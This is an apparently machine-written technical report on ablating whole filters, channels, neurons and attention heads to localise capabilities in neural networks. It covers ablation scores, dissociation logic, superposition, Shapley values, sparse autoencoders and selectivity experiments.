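# Localising model capabilities by ablating whole filters and channels in neural networks

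## Filters, channels, ablation and what it means to localise a capability

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Networks that recognise images or produce text have millions or billions of weights, and nobody assigns a job to any of them. Engineers noticed decades ago that they could delete a good share of a trained network, which is called pruning, and lose little performance. Researchers who want to know how a network works make similar deletions in an experiment called an ablation. They remove a part, test what the network can still do, and infer what the part contributed.

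When the deleted part is a whole filter, channel, neuron or attention head, pruning and ablation are nearly the same operation, so results from one can serve as evidence in the other. People usually want to use this evidence to show localisation, meaning that a capability, such as telling a 4 from a 9, depends on a small, identified set of parts and that the network's other capabilities do not depend on them. This is a much stronger claim than saying that removing the parts did damage, and it needs a good deal more evidence.

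### What leaves with one unit

A convolutional neural network, long the standard design for images, represents a picture as a stack of two-dimensional maps called channels. A colour photograph enters as three channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of channels into another. It produces each output channel with a separate filter, a small block of weights that it slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and usually sets negative results to zero. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge therefore produces a channel with large values wherever the image has vertical edges.

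*Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He and Xiao, 2023), a survey of more than 200 papers, divides each filter into kernels, one flat grid of weights per input channel. Suppose a layer has 64 input channels and 128 filters of size 3×3. Each filter has 64 kernels of nine weights, plus a bias, for a total of 577 parameters. If the next layer has 256 filters, also 3×3, each of those has 128 kernels, one per channel it receives. Deleting one filter from the earlier layer removes its output channel, so one kernel in each of the 256 later filters no longer has an input. Those kernels contain 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights. The deletion therefore removes 2,881 parameters, about four fifths of them from the later layer, even though it targeted only the earlier one. If batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, follows the earlier layer, the deleted channel's scale and shift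 are removed too.

Because filter and channel disappear together, He and Xiao treat "filter pruning" and "channel pruning" as two names for one operation.

If a hidden neuron in a fully connected layer has *n* inputs and feeds *m* neurons in the next layer, ablating it removes *n* incoming weights, one bias and *m* outgoing weights. With 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28×28 image) and ten neurons in the next layer, that is 795 parameters.

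Attention heads are part of the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer represents each word or piece of a word as a vector of fixed width. An attention head computes how strongly each position should draw on the others and moves information between them accordingly. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices set the strengths, the value matrix selects what to move, and the output matrix converts the result back to the full width. For vectors of width *d* and a head of width *h*, the matrices contain 4*dh* weights in total. With *d* = 768 and *h* = 64, deleting one head removes 196,608 weights, plus 192 biases if the query, key and value steps use them. The deletion leaves no later weights unused, because the head adds its output to a running vector that other heads and layers also add to. The next layer still receives 768 numbers, with one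 contribution missing.

In this report, "unit" means the smallest part of a network that a given study removes whole, whether that is a filter with its channel, a hidden neuron or an attention head.

Structured pruning deletes whole units, such as filters, while unstructured pruning deletes individual weights wherever they seem dispensable. According to He and Xiao, unstructured pruning often compresses a network further, but the smaller network runs faster only with special hardware or software, whereas a network with whole filters removed is narrower and runs faster on ordinary machines. The result of structured pruning is also easier to interpret when the aim is to locate a capability, because it is a list of units, each of which a researcher can inspect or delete again. An unstructured method might set nine weights in ten to zero but keep a few in every filter, leaving only a list of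 scattered coordinates. Structured pruning is coarser, however, since a filter that serves two functions has to be kept or removed as a whole.

### From lesions to pruned networks

Researchers inferred what parts of the brain do from the effects of damage long before artificial neural networks existed. In the nineteenth century, the physicians Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked different losses of language to damage in different areas of the brain. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the twentieth-century patient H.M., whom Brenda Milner and colleagues studied after surgeons had removed much of his hippocampus and the tissue around it. He could hardly form new memories, and researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. The same review calls the method only quasi-experimental, because researchers cannot rule out that some other characteristic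 the patient had before the lesion explains part of the deficit.

Lesions also cross the boundaries between brain regions. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* recounts that later researchers, using high-resolution MRI, scanned the brains Broca had described and found that the damage was larger and closer to the midline than he had reported.

Most of these practical difficulties disappear in neural networks. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that an experimenter can silence any neuron exactly and then record the activity of every other neuron, which is still hard in an animal. The experimenter can also run the undamaged network on the same inputs for comparison. The logical difficulty of inferring a function from a deficit remains.

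The word "ablation" came into computing from surgery and biology. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) credits this use of the word to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Those systems combined many hand-built modules, and their engineers knew what each module was supposed to do but could not tell how much it contributed to the whole. Newell therefore proposed removing modules and observing how performance changed.

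Most machine-learning papers now use "ablation study" more loosely, to mean dropping or varying a component, typically before training, and comparing final scores to justify a design. That experiment shows whether a network can learn to do the task without the component. Ablation for localisation removes a part from a trained network, which tests whether that network relies on it. The results can differ because a network trained without the part may have learned another way to do the task.

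Pruning has a separate history. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) cites Sietsma and Dow (1988), who studied how to remove connections or entire units with the least loss of performance and how to check groups of units for redundancy. LeCun and colleagues (1990) and Hassibi and Stork (1993) used second derivatives of the training objective to judge which parameters could be removed.

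He and Xiao's survey defines the modern goal of pruning as minimising the network's loss (its average error on the data) while keeping the number of filters below a fixed limit. A pruner looks for units that can be removed without harming performance, whereas someone running an ablation study looks for units that the network depends on heavily, and wants to know exactly what it can no longer do without them. Hütten and colleagues think this difference in aims is so deep that comparing the two kinds of study makes little sense. They argue that pruning usually ignores which component a parameter belongs to and often involves training extra machinery to choose what to remove. This is fair for unstructured pruning but looks too strong for structured pruning, which removes identifiable components by definition.

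"Dispensable" still means different things in pruning and in ablation studies. He and Xiao describe a pruning method that removes the filters closest to the centre of their layer's filters, on the grounds that the rest of the layer already carries the same information. Such a filter may still have a function, which its near-duplicates also perform. A pruner has no need to distinguish it from a filter that does nothing, so an experimenter would be wrong to read a list of pruned filters as a list of functionless ones.

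### The ablation score

The basic measurement is the same in both traditions. Choose a set of inputs *D*, measure the network's loss on it, remove unit *u*, and measure again:

score(*u*, *D*) = loss on *D* without *u* − loss on *D* with *u*

A positive score means that removing the unit made performance worse. Many studies use accuracy instead of loss and report the drop in percentage points. This reverses the subtraction, but a positive score still means worse performance. Removing a unit usually means setting its output to zero, though experimenters can substitute other values, and the choice can change the result.

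An ablation score measures a unit's importance for a particular set of inputs, not its importance in general. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the standard practice this way, with researchers measuring a component's importance for a particular task by disabling it and recording the effect on that task.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, give a clear small example. They trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 94.6% accuracy on 10,000 test images. They then removed single neurons by setting all incoming weights to zero. Because they had trained the network without biases, the neuron's output became exactly zero. (With a bias, it could have gone on emitting a constant.) Here is what five of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer turned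 out to contribute:

| Neuron removed | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Where the damage fell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points; 6 and 8 by about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Several digits, while accuracy on 5s rose by 5.7 |
| 20 | 14.6 | Some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mostly the digit 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Almost nowhere |

Meyes and colleagues name neuron 6 and three others as the best candidates for pruning. Neuron 12 has the largest score, but it is a poor candidate for localising any particular capability because removing it damages most of the task. Neuron 19 is the most interesting for localisation, though it ranks near the bottom by overall score. Its rank is low partly because each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so removing a neuron that mattered for only one digit could never lower overall accuracy by much more than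 ten points. Ranking units by their effect on average performance will therefore systematically place specialised units lower on the list.

Removing neuron 3 made the network better at recognising 5s, so a score can be negative on some inputs. Meyes and colleagues suspect that training sacrifices accuracy on a few examples of one digit to get many more of another right. These results come from one very small network, so they illustrate the measurement but should not count as evidence about networks in general.

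The score measures the effect of removing one unit at a time. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, most lesion research has also worked this way, from the early patients to modern experiments that switch cells off with light. Experimenters can also remove pairs or larger groups, and when Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of neurons, the damage exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. The obstacle is the number of combinations. Twenty neurons make a manageable 190 pairs, but a layer of 512 filters makes 130,816.

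### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Saying that a set of units is where a network performs a task, as a large ablation score can suggest, involves three separate properties. The units are *necessary* for a capability if it fails when they are removed. They are *sufficient* if it survives when everything else is removed. Their removal is *specific* if the network's other capabilities remain largely intact.

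Any of these can hold without the others. Removing every filter in the first layer of an image network makes all recognition fail, so those filters are necessary for identifying cats, but also for identifying everything else. If a network has two complete copies of a mechanism, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing one copy then gives an ablation score of zero, even though the network uses the mechanism.

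Localising a capability, as defined above, requires finding a small set of units that is necessary for the capability and specific to it. The set must be small because nine tenths of a network will be necessary for almost anything. It does not have to be sufficient. For example, the only parts of a network specific to recognising dogs might be six late filters, which depend on edge detectors that every category shares. If we kept only those six filters, recognition would fail, but that would not refute the claim that the capability is localised in them. Sufficiency is the right test for the stronger claim that a set of units, including shared ones, carries out the whole computation.

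Neuroscientists have long argued about whether damage can show that a brain structure is necessary for a function. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses an argument by Grobstein, who held that a lesion in one place alters the behaviour of distant tissue, so circuitry that is able to support a function may stop expressing it. On his view, lesion studies can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour but not that it is necessary. According to the review, he is right when the effect of a lesion changes with time or context, or when more than one structure can support the function. Researchers can infer necessity when the link between damage and symptom is stable over time and across people.

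Part of this worry disappears with artificial networks. A trained network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so it does not slowly recover between the ablation and the test. But it may still have alternative routes, and the deletion still disturbs distant parts, because every later layer receives inputs unlike those it had in training. The same review also raises the question of whether a damaged region was necessary if the symptom lasts only until the surviving circuitry adapts. The same question applies to an artificial network that regains a capability after one more epoch of training. A sensible approach is to define necessity relative to the network as it stands, and to report separately whether a little retraining restores the capability.

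### Double dissociation

Testing for specificity requires at least two tasks, and neuropsychology has a standard design for it. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, defines a dissociation as a case where a lesion impairs function A but spares function B. A double dissociation adds a lesion elsewhere that impairs B but spares A.

A hypothetical network receives a picture of a coloured digit and has to name both the digit and the colour, each from ten options. Guessing would score 10% on either task. An experimenter removes three groups of filters one at a time, restoring each group before removing the next.

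| Filters removed | Digit accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% |
| Group A | 41% | 97% |
| Group B | 95% | 38% |
| Group C | 60% | 71% |

Deleting group A lowers performance by 55 points on digits and one point on colours, but this result alone doesn't show that the two tasks depend on different filters. Naming digits might simply be harder, so that any damage of this size disrupts it, while naming colours is easy enough to survive. Group B rules out this explanation, because deleting it severely impairs colour naming and leaves digit naming intact. Together, the results for A and B show that the two tasks depend on different filters to a substantial degree. Deleting group C causes general damage, which doesn't support a claim of localisation for either task.

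Even in the clean pair of results, the network without group A still names 41% of digits correctly, four times the rate of guessing, so part of the capability lies elsewhere or has a backup. The table also doesn't show whether a filter group is sufficient for a task, and it covers only two tasks. A group that looks specific to digits might also matter for letters, which the table doesn't include. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites Young and colleagues' warning that both single and double dissociations can mislead about function.

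Ablation experiments often find a component whose damage impairs one capability and spares another, but no component with the reverse effect. Hütten and colleagues studied DETR, a transformer that draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. They zeroed randomly chosen blocks of weights in one type of component at a time, with 100 random draws for each level of damage. When they zeroed half the weights in the decoder's cross-attention, which brings information from the image into the part of the network that produces the boxes, the measure of box placement fell by 26 points. Naming had held steady at every lower level of damage. Damage to the encoder's self-attention, which builds up the description of the image, reduced box placement by 39 points and naming by 29.

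Cross-attention matters more for placing boxes than for naming what is in them, at least under moderate damage. This is a single dissociation, because none of the four component types that Hütten and colleagues tested in DETR showed the reverse pattern, with naming badly hurt and box placement spared. They had also predicted that box placement would be the more fragile of the two measures whatever they damaged, so a difference in fragility explains the result about as well as a division of labour does.

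### When a function has no single place

These tests work best when each unit has a single function. Barrett and colleagues report that neuroscientists have found relatively few neurons with a clear, nameable preference, and that neurons with ambiguous responses often carry a good deal of information about the task, especially when researchers analyse them as a population. Artificial networks can also use distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents a feature or function, and each of those units also takes part in other patterns. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A layer of 100 neurons could represent several hundred features this way, with tolerable interference as long as only a few are active at once. Removing one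 neuron from such a layer weakens many features slightly and may eliminate none of them, so the ablation scores will be small and spread across many neurons even though the network depends heavily on what the layer computes.

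## Theory: what deleting one unit shows when a function is spread over several

A network of two or three units is enough to show how deleting a single unit can mislead, and it is easy to follow by hand, unlike a layer of 100 neurons that carries several hundred features.

### Units that back one another up

Suppose an output fires if h1 + h2 + h3 is at least 1, and each of the three units equals 1 whenever there is a wheel in the picture. If there is a wheel, deleting h1 lowers the sum from 3 to 2, so the output still fires. Deleting only h2 or only h3 has the same result. All three ablation scores are therefore zero, and a researcher who tested the units one by one would conclude that none of them has anything to do with wheels. Testing pairs would not help, because the remaining unit still reaches the threshold. The output stops firing only when all three are deleted, so the units are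 necessary as a group even though none is necessary individually.

The interaction between a group of units is the effect of deleting them together minus the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. For the wheel detector, the joint effect is 1 (the output falls from 1 to 0) and the single effects add up to 0, so the interaction is +1. A positive interaction is typical of units that can substitute for one another, and Meyes and colleagues' pairs of digit neurons had one.

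Interactions can also be negative. If the wheel detector needed a sum of 3 instead of 1, deleting any single unit would stop it from firing. The three single effects would add up to 3, but deleting all three units together would have an effect of only 1, so the interaction would be 1 − 3 = −2.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) give two more examples in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They rank neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's value helps to predict an image's class. In the first example, two neurons with identical outputs both rank high, although the network could do without one of them if the other's outgoing weights were adjusted. In the second, an exclusive-or, the class is 1 when exactly one of two neurons is on. If all four combinations of on and off are equally common, neither neuron alone helps to predict the class,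 so both have a mutual information of zero.

Ablation does better than mutual information on the exclusive-or. Holding either neuron at zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so each scores 50 points. Holding both at zero also leaves 50%, so the interaction is −50 points. Neither neuron can do any of the job without the other, although the two scores of 50 make it look as if each does half.

Only testing every possible subset of units would reveal all the interactions between them. Each unit is either present or deleted, so *n* units require 2^n runs. Three units require 8 runs, the 20 neurons in the first layer of Meyes and colleagues' network require 1,048,576, and a layer of 512 filters requires about 10^154, which is too many for any computer.

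### What Shapley values average away

A common compromise comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and the same formula can divide the damage from deleting a whole group of units among its members. Put the units in some order, delete them one after another, and note how much extra damage each deletion does. A unit's Shapley value is its extra damage averaged over every possible order. If v(S) is the damage from deleting the set S, the value of unit *i* is

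φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S go before *i*.

Damage here means the fall in the output when a wheel is present. In the wheel detector, only the last deletion does any damage. Each unit comes last in a third of the deletion orders, so each gets a value of 1/3, which is a clear improvement on three scores of zero. The problem with these values appears when we compare the detector with other networks built from the same three units.

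| How the output works | Damage from deleting one | From deleting two | From deleting three | Interaction of all three | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires if the sum is at least 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| Fires if the sum is at least 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1/3 |
| Equals the average of the three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, but disabling the output requires deleting three units in the top row and only one in the middle row. Shapley values lose this difference because they average over contexts, so researchers who report them should also report the single scores and the joint effect.

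The average also gives a lot of weight to badly damaged networks. In about half of the orders, unit *i* is removed after at least half of the other units, and its importance in a network that damaged may have little to do with its importance in the whole one. An exact calculation also still requires testing every subset of units, so in practice people sample random orders. Sampling 1,000 orders of 512 filters takes about half a million runs.

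### Features that lie between the units

Interactions are not the only source of trouble. Take two units that carry two numbers, *x* and *y*, in mixed form:

h1 = (x + y)/√2 and h2 = (x − y)/√2

The next layer recovers both values exactly, *x* as (h1 + h2)/√2 and *y* as (h1 − h2)/√2. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 4, the units hold 4.24 and −1.41, and the next layer computes 2 and 4 from them.

If h2 is deleted, the next layer gets (x + y)/2 for both features, which is 3 for each. Deleting h1 instead gives (x − y)/2 for *x* and (y − x)/2 for *y*, or −1 and 1. Either way, each feature keeps half of its own signal, mixed with half of the other's, so neither unit is specific to *x* or *y*.

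More thorough testing does not solve this. Suppose *x* and *y* vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, and error is measured as mean squared error. Deleting either unit adds 0.5 to the error on *x* and 0.5 to the error on *y*, and deleting both adds 1 to each, so the interaction is zero. A researcher who tested all four subsets of the two units still could not tell the features apart, because every deletion raises the error on both by the same amount.

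The experimenter can remove *x* without affecting *y* by deleting a direction instead of a unit. Since (h1 + h2)/√2 equals *x*, the experimenter computes this quantity and subtracts x/√2 from each unit, which leaves y/√2 in h1 and −y/√2 in h2. The next layer then computes 0 for *x* and the correct value for *y*. This works because the network represents the two features on perpendicular axes, which are diagonal to the axes of h1 and h2.

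In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, which people often confuse. Each unit is *polysemantic* because it responds to both features. But the directions of the two features are still at right angles, so neither interferes with the other, and the network is not representing more features than it has dimensions. Whether a unit looks polysemantic can depend entirely on the choice of axes.

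### Why a nonlinearity can favour single units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer like the one in the rotated example as having no *privileged basis*. One could apply any invertible linear transformation to the layer's activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network with different units but identical behaviour. So there is no reason to expect a single unit in such a layer to be meaningful.

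Most hidden layers also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If a ReLU is applied to the rotated pair, again with *x* at 2 and *y* at 4, the second unit's −1.41 becomes 0 and the next layer recovers 3 and 3, just as if the unit had been deleted. If the network had stored *x* in one unit and *y* in the other, both positive values would have passed through unchanged. Rotation can now cause errors, which creates pressure during training to align features with units.

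Elhage and colleagues count convolutional channels and the neurons in a transformer's fully connected layers as having a privileged basis, and word embeddings and the transformer's running vector (the *residual stream*) as lacking one. Attention heads are in between. Each head computes its own attention pattern, so the boundary between two heads is real, but the coordinates of the value vectors inside a head can rotate freely. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether a neuron has a meaning, but doesn't guarantee that the neuron has one.

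### More features than units

The strongest pressure to spread a function over several units is a shortage of units. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart gave the classic account of distributed representation in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. They contrasted it with local representation, where each thing the network can represent gets its own unit. In *coarse coding*, one of their schemes, each unit responds to a broad range of values that overlaps with the ranges of other units, so only the combination of active units identifies the exact value.

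In a small example, six detectors stand in a ring, and each responds to a spot of light at its own position or at either neighbouring one. A single spot switches on three detectors, and that set of three identifies its position. If any one detector is deleted, the six positions still produce six different patterns, so no position was stored in the missing detector alone. Two spots at once can be ambiguous, because spots at positions 1 and 4 switch on all six detectors, and so do spots at positions 2 and 5. Hinton and his co-authors recognised that coarse coding works only if the things to represent are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time.

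Superposition also depends on sparsity. Shi and colleagues work out the simplest possible case, in which two features share one unit. The first feature raises the unit's value by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so a positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value indicates the second. Errors occur only when both features are present and cancel. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, the total expected squared error is 2p². If the unit carried only one feature and the network always treated the other as absent, the error would be *p*. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

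Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. Their network compresses *n* features into *m* hidden units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature *i*. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss weights each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's importance.

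With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When all five features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

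For a purely linear version of the network, Elhage and colleagues break the loss into two terms, writing Iᵢ for the importance of feature *i*:

L ≈ Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second, over pairs of different features, is the interference between directions that are not at right angles. In a linear network it is never worth storing more features than there are units. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. When only one feature is active, a feature on the opposite side gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so it adds no error.

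These results come from tiny networks with synthetic features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far they extend to real networks. The geometry, at least, does not depend on features differing in importance. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same network with equally important features and finds that directions have to overlap once the network represents more features than it has units, even while it still leaves some features out.

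### Deleting units from a triangle of features

Two units can also represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Feature 1 points along unit 1, in the direction (1, 0), while features 2 and 3 point along (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that this recovers any single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. If all three features are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no method of reading could distinguish that from a blank input.

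The table gives the three readings, in order, when one feature is active at strength 1.

| Active feature | Intact network | Unit 1 deleted | Unit 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Deleting unit 1 erases feature 1 and weakens features 2 and 3 by a quarter. Deleting unit 2 leaves feature 1 unchanged but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

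Suppose a later layer counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. Deleting unit 1 then destroys recognition of feature 1 only, and deleting unit 2 destroys recognition of features 2 and 3 only, which is a double dissociation. But unit 1 also carried a quarter of the signal for features 2 and 3. Accuracy doesn't reflect that loss because their readings stay above the threshold, whereas a continuous measure, such as the readings themselves, would.

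The result also depends on the triangle's orientation. If we rotate it by 45 degrees, and rotate the next layer's weights to match, the network behaves exactly as before. But deleting unit 1 now removes 50% of feature 1's reading, 93% of feature 2's and 7% of feature 3's. Deleting unit 2 removes 50%, 7% and 93% respectively. An ablation study would therefore assign feature 2 to unit 1 and feature 3 to unit 2, whereas before the rotation it would have assigned feature 1 to unit 1.

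If a feature's direction has length 1 and the next layer reads the feature along that same direction, deleting a unit reduces the reading by a fraction equal to the square of the direction's component on that unit. For a feature spread equally over 100 units, each component is 0.1, so deleting one unit removes 1% of the reading. A loss this small would have no noticeable effect unless later layers operate close to a threshold.

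### When deleting a unit does isolate a function

Deleting a unit or a small group of units isolates a function only if three conditions hold. First, the feature's direction must lie along those units, and other features must have little or no component there (feature 1 in the unturned triangle meets the first half of this condition but not the second). Second, other units must not be able to take over the function. Third, the deletion must have much the same effect whether or not other units are missing, because otherwise the score describes a combination of units.

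A small ablation score is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. A unit can have a small score because it does nothing, because other units compensate for its loss, or because it contributes only a small share, such as one hundredth, to every function. A large loss on one task, with no loss on others under a continuous measure, has fewer explanations besides the unit contributing specifically to that task.

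Evidence so far is mixed on how often real networks meet these conditions. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that sub-tasks shared neurons even in small networks with synthetic parity tasks, and that the amount of sharing varied with the random seed. Amjad and colleagues found considerable redundancy in one layer of an image network, where about 250 neurons had to be removed before classification failed, although 100 of them were enough to sustain it.

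The most encouraging result for language models comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored each unit with a gradient-based estimate of its effect, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced all the others with their average values. They then replaced only the selected units, to check that the model failed to choose the right verb form without them.

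Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units at the neurons just after the nonlinearity than at the same layer's output, where a matrix has mixed those neurons together. This is what one would expect if the nonlinearity creates a privileged basis by aligning features with units. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons, each counted separately at every word position, controlled the choice almost completely. These experiments tested sufficiency and necessity on four kinds of template sentence, but not whether the same neurons also matter for something else.

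### Deleting directions instead of units

If features lie between units, the obvious alternative is to delete directions. To remove a direction *u* of length 1 from the activations *h*, an experimenter computes how far *h* extends along it and subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

Deleting a feature's direction works fully for the rotated pair but only partly for the triangle. Deleting feature 2's direction removes feature 2, but it also reduces the readings of features 1 and 3 by a quarter, because their directions overlap with it. In general, the fraction of another feature's reading that is lost equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. No choice of direction avoids this when there are more features than units.

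A sparse autoencoder allows a more selective kind of deletion. It is a separate small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each entry in the list is a *latent*, with a direction dⱼ and a strength zⱼ that the autoencoder computes for every input and that is usually zero. Ablating latent *j* means subtracting zⱼdⱼ, the amount the autoencoder attributes to it on that input. If the three readings of the triangle are treated as latents and only feature 1 is active, latent 2 has strength zero, so ablating it subtracts nothing and leaves feature 1 intact. The method still errs when features are active together. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, interference lowers both readings to 0.5, so ablating latent 2 removes only half of what feature 2 contributed.

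We knew the directions beforehand in the triangle, but the autoencoder has to find them in a trained network, which causes most of the difficulties.

The method can work. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to infer people's professions from texts in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A human annotator examined the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Ablating 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 18.2% to 50.0%. Ablating latents also worked better than ablating neurons in a related comparison, but the experimenters set the latents to zero and the neurons to their average, so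 the choice of unit wasn't the only difference.

A failure called *absorption* counts against this. It can arise when one feature occurs only alongside a broader one, as "short" occurs only where a word begins with S. An autoencoder is penalised for every active latent, so it can reduce the penalty by making the "short" latent carry both features and leaving the "begins with S" latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but ablating the "begins with S" latent has no effect on "short", and ablating the "short" latent also deletes the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues, whose work the survey recounts, found this in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the latent for "short" cut the model's preference for the right first letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Absorption does not require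 superposition, because the penalty alone can cause it even when the two features are at right angles.

Autoencoders also split features across latents. In GPT-2 small, according to the survey, one yes-or-no fact about the position of a name was split across at least ten latents, each active on its own small group of prompts. Ablating them one at a time again gives many small scores. Other features need more than one direction. Several language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane. Deleting one direction in that plane flattens the circle into a line, which makes some days hard to tell apart but doesn't remove any of them.

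The directions an autoencoder finds may also be wrong. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found only three of the directions, although a third design found nearly all of them. The researchers also froze part of the autoencoders for a real language model at random starting values. These partly frozen versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, on a test of how easily people or models can describe the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. A more demanding test, on a known mechanism in GPT-2 small, separated trained directions from frozen ones by a wide margin. I would put more weight on that kind of test, since a direction's usefulness for ablation depends on what happens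 when it is removed.

Even a good autoencoder leaves a remainder that its latents don't describe. Marks and colleagues found that deleting this remainder from the residual stream badly disrupted their model, so the latents did not capture everything the model was using.

These difficulties have made plain neurons look better than they did a few years ago. Arora and colleagues needed about as few neurons as autoencoder latents in their experiments, and using neurons requires no extra network and leaves no reconstruction error. It is less clear whether neurons or latents identify what is particular to a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks in five language models and found that ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples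 typically made up only about 4% of the important neurons in any one example. In their preliminary results, learned features also failed to be both specific to a task and consistent across its examples.

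## Experiments that delete single filters from trained image networks

Recognising each class is a separate task for an image classifier, so researchers can delete a filter and measure how much performance drops on each of hundreds of classes, such as bedrooms and waterfalls. The first influential experiments instead measured the drop in average performance across all classes, which started a dispute about whether filters that respond to one class matter at all.

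### Class selectivity and average performance

By 2018, researchers had published many pictures of filters that seemed to detect specific things such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. The pictures showed what made a filter respond, but not whether the network's performance depended on that filter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). In each trained network, they held one neuron or one whole channel at zero and measured the change in performance on test images.

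They compared this damage with the unit's *class selectivity*:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class where that average is highest, and μ_rest is its average activity across all other classes. A channel's activity is its average over all positions in the image. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for every class scores 0.

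The index measures selectivity for a single class, so it can understate a filter's selectivity for a group of classes. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. If a filter responded equally to all six animals and never to a vehicle, it would separate the two groups perfectly, but its μ_rest would be 5/9 of its μ_max and its selectivity only 0.29.

Deleting units gave little evidence that the networks relied most on their selective ones. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1, and deleting many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so deleting the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.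 In the ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than unselective ones.

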